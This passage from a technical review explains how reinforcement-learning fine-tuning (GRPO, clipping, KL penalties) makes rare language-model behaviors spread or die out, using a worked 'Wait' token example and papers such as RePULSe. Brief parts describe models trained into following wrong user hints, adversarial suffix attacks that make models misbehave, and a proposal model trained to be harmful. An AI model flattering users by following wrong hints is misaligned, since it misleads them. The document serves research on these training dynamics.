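With one such update every 10 training steps, the original weights still make up half of the average after about 690 steps. On a 1.5B reasoning model, a moving reference raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. On a 3B model that answers questions with a search engine, it raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%.

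The same paper also addresses the problem that a penalty acts directly only on sampled tokens. Its solution computes the KL divergence exactly for 32 likely tokens at each position and estimates the rest from one additional sample. The forward-KL version uses the 32 tokens that the reference policy ranks highest. If "Wait" is among them, the penalty directly pushes its logit by β(π_ref − π_θ) at every visit, even if training has made it so rare that the model no longer samples it.

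This version reached 42.3% on the search questions, while the reverse-KL version, which chooses the tokens from the sampling policy, reached 36.4%. The reverse-KL version caught up only when given an extra term that moves probability from the top tokens to all the others. These results fit the idea that restoring lost options helps, though the experiment doesn't track individual rare tokens.

### Keeping or dropping the penalty

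The DAPO team dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and save the memory that a reference model uses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. But Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

The results of Yao and colleagues support both sides. Adding K3 to the loss had mixed effects on the 1.7B model, improved the 4B model on all six benchmarks, and made the 30B model worse on all six. Model size alone doesn't explain this pattern.

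Mathematics scores may also not reflect the main benefit of a penalty, which is to preserve abilities that the current rewards don't measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests this by training Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. In the table, 100 means a model kept all its mathematical ability during chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty.

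| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | KL among correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B | −340 | 45 | 46 |

The penalized models still made 78% to 104% of the chat gains that the unpenalized models made. The −340 comes mostly from one benchmark, and this kind of score exaggerates differences when the unpenalized model lost little. Even so, the forward KL preserved far more than the reverse KL in the two larger models.

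This is consistent with the finding that K1 in the reward works better than K3 in the loss. The forward KL in this experiment uses responses that the reference policy generated before training. The model keeps training on them even if it would no longer generate them, whereas GRPO's K3 term depends on the model's own samples. Stored examples therefore preserve a rare behavior that training might eliminate much more reliably.

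CoKL, the method in the last column, preserves the proportions among correct responses but lets their total probability rise. A rare correct solution therefore keeps its share relative to other correct solutions, and the penalty doesn't stop the probability of wrong answers from falling.

A penalty with a fixed β may still be too weak to preserve several ways of solving a problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. With a small β, even a small advantage can be enough. If two strategies start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, the closed-form optimum makes the better one 12 times as likely as the other at β = 0.04, and about 10^43 times as likely at β = 0.001.

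In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GRPO's accuracy dropped abruptly late in training both with and without a KL penalty. The two versions also scored the same on AIME 2025 and 2026, at 40.0% and 43.3% for Qwen3-4B. Scores rose to 48.3% and 56.7% when the researchers prompted the model with four different strategies per problem during training and penalized uneven growth among them. The prompts alone brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain depended on balancing the strategies.

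## One rare behavior followed through training

Suppose a model checks its own algebra in 1 of 1,000 responses, right after it finishes a solution, and always starts the check with "Wait". "Wait" is the forking token, with probability p = 0.001 at a point that every response reaches. Training uses the settings from *DAPO*. In each rollout step, the model generates 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and is updated 16 times, with clip limits of 0.8 and 1.28. The example has two versions, in which responses with the check earn either one point more or one point less than all others.

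### Eight instances per rollout step

Each rollout step produces 8,192 responses, which contain 8.2 checks on average and usually between 5 and 11. Two checks land in the same group only about once in 16 rollout steps, so nearly every check is in a group with 15 ordinary responses. A one-in-a-million behavior would appear about once in 122 rollout steps.

Each of the 16 updates uses 512 responses, and about 60% of the updates contain no check at all. (The case leaves out dynamic sampling. If the check were the only source of reward differences, the trainer would have to go through about 32,000 prompts to fill one batch with mixed groups.)

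The eight instances also come from different prompts. *DAPO*'s dataset has 17,000 prompts, so each prompt comes up about once in 33 rollout steps and would yield a check about once in 2,100 steps. If the model had to learn the behavior separately for each prompt, it would learn almost nothing during a normal training run. The updates from the eight instances add up only because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

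The worked case assumes that a single number, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), sets how likely "Wait" is at every fork, so an update at one fork applies equally at all the others. It also assumes that no other kind of sample affects this number. Each lone instance moves the log-odds by 0.01. This step size is illustrative, and the real one depends on the model, the optimizer and the learning rate.

### The behavior earns a reward

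When the response containing the check is the only one rewarded in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible for a group of that size, and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each. By the end of the rollout step, the eight instances have raised the probability of "Wait" from 0.001 to about 0.00109.

The clip has no effect yet, because a ratio of 1.09 is far below the upper bound of 1.28. The number of instances limits the rise, but as "Wait" becomes more probable, the next batch contains more instances and growth accelerates. After nine rollout steps, p is about 0.0032 and each batch contains about 27 checks.

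Those 27 instances would raise p by a factor of 1.30, slightly more than the upper clipping limit allows. From here on, clipping removes the gradient at the fork for checks that come late in the batch. p keeps growing by a factor of about 1.28 per rollout step, or slightly more when an update overshoots, and takes about ten steps to reach 0.05.

Once p exceeds 0.05, clipping limits the rise of "Wait" less effectively, because it masks only the rewarded "Wait" tokens. The ordinary responses in the same groups have negative advantages, and penalizing their usual token, "So", also raises the log-odds of "Wait". "So" keeps its gradient until its own ratio falls below 0.8. It supplies a fraction p of the total push on the log-odds, which is only a thousandth at first. At p = 0.1 it supplies a tenth, but each batch then contains about 800 checks, and a tenth of the total push from that many checks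 is enough to raise the ratio for "Wait" well past the upper clipping limit. By the same calculation, p passes one half about four rollout steps after reaching 0.05.

| Probability of "Wait" | Rollout steps | Main limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.003 | 9 | Number of instances |
| 0.003 to 0.05 | About 10 | Upper clip limit on "Wait" |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | About 4 | Both clip limits, with overshoot |
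| Near 1 | Open-ended | Few groups with contrast, and the KL penalty if there is one |

The stages come in the same order at other step sizes, but their lengths change. If each instance moved the log-odds by only 0.001, the clip would have no effect for about the first 120 rollout steps. At the original step size, a behavior that starts at one in a million would need about 12,200 rollout steps to reach one in a thousand. Almost all of that time would be spent waiting for instances of the behavior, and Clip-Higher can't shorten that wait.

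Larger groups help somewhat. With 128 prompts and 64 responses each, the expected number of checks is still 8.2, but a check that is the only one in its group gets an advantage of 7.94 instead of 3.87.

Adding GRPO's KL penalty with β = 0.04 would hardly change the rise, because its downward pull never exceeds β. The penalty matters near the end. At p = 0.99, 85% of groups contain only checks and so have no differences in reward, while the KL term still acts on every response. At about that point, the penalty balances the upward push from the reward.

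### Why the clip acts at the fork

All the tokens of a check share one advantage, but clipping affects them very differently depending on their probability. Once the model has written "Wait", a continuation such as "let me check" is likely. If the 200 tokens of the check have probabilities around 0.95, the upper limit can't affect them because it is above 1, and their probabilities would have to fall to about 0.76 to reach the lower limit. "Wait" itself has a probability of 0.001, so a tiny change in that probability can take it to either limit.

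The update to each likely token's own logit is proportional to 1 − 0.95, so the updates to 200 of them total about ten times the update to "Wait". But in the tabular case, they affect only what follows "Wait". Rewarding the likely tokens makes checks more uniform but not more frequent. Penalizing them makes the model more likely to do something other than check after writing "Wait". The frequency of the behavior is the probability of writing "Wait" times the probability of then checking, so a developer who tracks only the word "Wait" could miss part of the change.

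Some behaviors involve several unlikely choices. For example, if a check requires an unusual method, the token where the model picks that method is a second forking token, and clipping can limit its update too.

### The behavior earns a penalty

With the penalty, the signs reverse, and a lone check gets an advantage of −3.87. The eight instances in the first rollout step lower the probability of "Wait" from 0.001 to about 0.00092. At that probability, the next batch contains about 7.5 instances on average, and the one after that contains fewer still.

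| Probability of "Wait" | Rollout steps since the start | Instances per rollout step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.0005 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 110 | 0.82 |
| 0.00001 | 1,210 | 0.082 |
| 0.000001 | 12,200 | 0.0082 |

Making the behavior ten times rarer takes about 230 sampled instances, however rare it has already become. Each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many responses as the last to find those instances, and reaching a rate of one in a million takes about 100 million responses.

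Clipping has no effect during this decline. A penalized "Wait" passes the lower limit only if a batch lowers p by more than 20%, and the largest drop is 8%, in the first rollout step. With a step size five times as large, clipping would take effect only in the first three rollout steps. Loosening the lower limit therefore barely helps remove a behavior that is already this rare.

A KL penalty can stop the decline. With β = 0.04 and GRPO's K3 estimator, the penalty offsets about 9% of the push against "Wait" at p = 0.0001 and all of it at p = 0.00001, where the decline stops. With β = 0.001, the decline would stop at a probability about 40 times lower, which no realistic run would get near.

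### Why removal slows

The slowdown also appears in a model with no groups, clipping or KL penalty. Take a policy with two actions: the behavior, with probability p, and everything else. The behavior earns Δ less. The earlier formula for the average change in a logit, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, also derive, gives for the behavior:

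p · (−Δ + Δp) = −Δp(1 − p)

The other action's logit rises by the same amount. If the unit of time absorbs the step size and the resulting factor of 2, the log-odds fall at a rate of Δp(1 − p). A change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so:

dp/dt = −Δp²(1 − p)²

One factor of p comes from sampling, because the model must produce the behavior before training can penalize it. The other comes from softmax, because a given change in the log-odds moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount. When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and the equation has a simple solution:

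p(t) ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + Δt)

Each halving of p takes twice as long as the one before, whereas exponential decay would halve p at regular intervals. Going from 0.001 to 0.0005 takes 1,000/Δ units of time, and the next halving takes 2,000/Δ.

Rewarding the behavior instead of penalizing it reverses the sign of the equation. In the time a reward takes to raise the behavior's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, an equal penalty lowers it only from 0.001 to 0.0005.

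Mei and colleagues prove a more general version for any finite number of actions. With exact gradients, the shortfall in average reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential, but the resulting policy still gives every action some probability, so the bonus is little use if the aim is to eliminate the behavior.

When a behavior appears only once in a group, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up its decline without changing the shape, because it multiplies the update by a constant G/√(G − 1), or about 4.1 for groups of 16. Without it, the worked case would take about 450 rollout steps to reach 0.0001 instead of 110. When a behavior still appears several times per group, the standard deviation shrinks along with p, and in the large-group limit p falls roughly as 1/t². This faster phase ends when p drops below about 1/G.

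The derivation assumes a constant reward gap, updates that follow the average gradient, and only two actions. A third action can matter a great deal when the rare behavior earns a reward. In one example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. At first, the logit of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one.

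The most important assumption is that training on other samples doesn't change the log-odds of "Wait". If penalties on related behaviors lowered them by even a small constant amount per rollout step, p would eventually fall exponentially. In the worked case, a constant decrease of 0.01 per step, as much as a single instance causes, would exceed the decrease from the instances themselves once p fell below about 0.00012. The next tenfold reduction would then take at most 230 rollout steps instead of 1,100. Generalization could also hinder removal if other rewards raised the log-odds of "Wait".

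### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether the slowdown occurs in a real network. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a". The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained any word from a list of mostly swear words. Responses were at most two tokens long, so they could calculate the exact total probability of bad outputs. Estimating such a small probability from samples would have been much noisier.

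They tested their own method, RePULSe, against PPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. PPO and RLOO cut the probability of bad outputs quickly at the start, then hardly any further. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, as expected, because removing an output that appears once in 10,000 responses barely changes the average.

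Clipping can't explain the plateau, because PPO used each batch for only one update. The main comparison also had no KL penalty. The shortage of samples is therefore the most likely cause, and the continued fall under RePULSe supports this. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the curves follow 1/t. The word list may also include words that the classifier doesn't score as especially toxic. With one prompt and two tokens, the model had little chance to generalize from other samples, so the test matches the derivation more closely than ordinary training would.

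RePULSe adds a second language model, the proposal, which learns to write the bad outputs that the main model is still most likely to produce. Each training step works like this:

1. The main model samples responses and gets an ordinary RLOO update.
2. The proposal samples its own responses. The algorithm reweights them to match a target distribution, which multiplies each response's probability under the main model by a factor that grows as the reward falls.
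3. A second loss lowers the main model's probability for the reweighted responses.
4. The proposal gets an update too, so that it keeps up as the main model changes.

In the two-action model, this removes one factor of p. If every response in step 3 shows the bad behavior, the size of the update to the log-odds no longer depends on how often the main model samples that behavior, and p falls exponentially. The actual target still gives more weight to likely responses, so if p became small enough, good responses would make up most of the target again and p would fall slowly again. Restricting the target to responses below a reward threshold would avoid this, but it performed worse in limited tests, possibly because the proposal gets no training signal from batches with no responses below the threshold.

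The two larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad responses. One trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct on responses of up to 20 tokens, and the other trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on responses of up to 100. A response counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. On held-out prompts, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average return and the frequency of bad responses than the baselines did, mainly when bad responses were rare. The baselines included RLOO with extra penalties on low rewards and a version of RePULSe that used the main model as its own proposal.

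These results are weaker evidence about the sampling bottleneck than the toy experiment. The Llama runs used a KL coefficient of 2. If a bad response scores ten points below a normal one, the best policy under that penalty reduces its probability relative to the normal one by a factor of only about 150, so the baselines may have been near that limit rather than short of samples. Each Llama evaluation also used 10,000 responses, too few to precisely measure a behavior much rarer than one in a thousand.

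Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model misbehave when added to a prompt. RePULSe seemed to lower the attack's success rate, but they attacked only ten prompts, and they counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad.

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step because two models generate responses. The main comparisons gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe's main model got half as many updates. This had little effect because training was close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had twice as many passes through the prompts. If the main model already misbehaves very rarely, the proposal model may have too little to learn from. The proposal model is also trained to be harmful, so leaking a capable one would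 be dangerous.

### Behaviors that the reward doesn't target

The reward gap Δ in the derivation doesn't have to be intentional. If a grader scores only final answers, and responses with a check are right more often, checking has a positive gap. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this kind of indirect selection. For any fixed property of a response, which they call a trait, the change in its average level T after an update is:

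ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait's score in a response, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. Biologists know this as the Price equation, without its second term, which covers traits whose scores change during the update. For a behavior that is either present or absent, it reduces to:

Δp = p(ω̄ − 1)

The average ω̄ covers only responses with the behavior. If checks become 9% more likely on average, their frequency rises from 0.001 to 0.00109, as in the first rollout step of the worked case. The formula accounts for clipping, shared weights and unrelated rewards because they all affect ω, but it doesn't predict ω.

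Soubki and colleagues first trained a tabular GRPO policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended on a hidden quality score. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common and one that correlated negatively became rarer, although neither affected the reward. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt and a reward only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The Price equation closely tracked this change over 100 updates. Because the equation holds for any update, the agreement mainly confirms that the sampling estimates were accurate.

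Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also studies why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers find the pressures behind misaligned traits and change them, instead of penalizing the behavior afterwards.

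For rare behaviors, such measurements have too few samples, just as training does. Soubki and colleagues estimated each change in hint-following from 1,024 responses per version of the hint. A behavior that occurs in one of every thousand responses would appear about once in a sample of that size, and probably not at all after training had begun to remove it.
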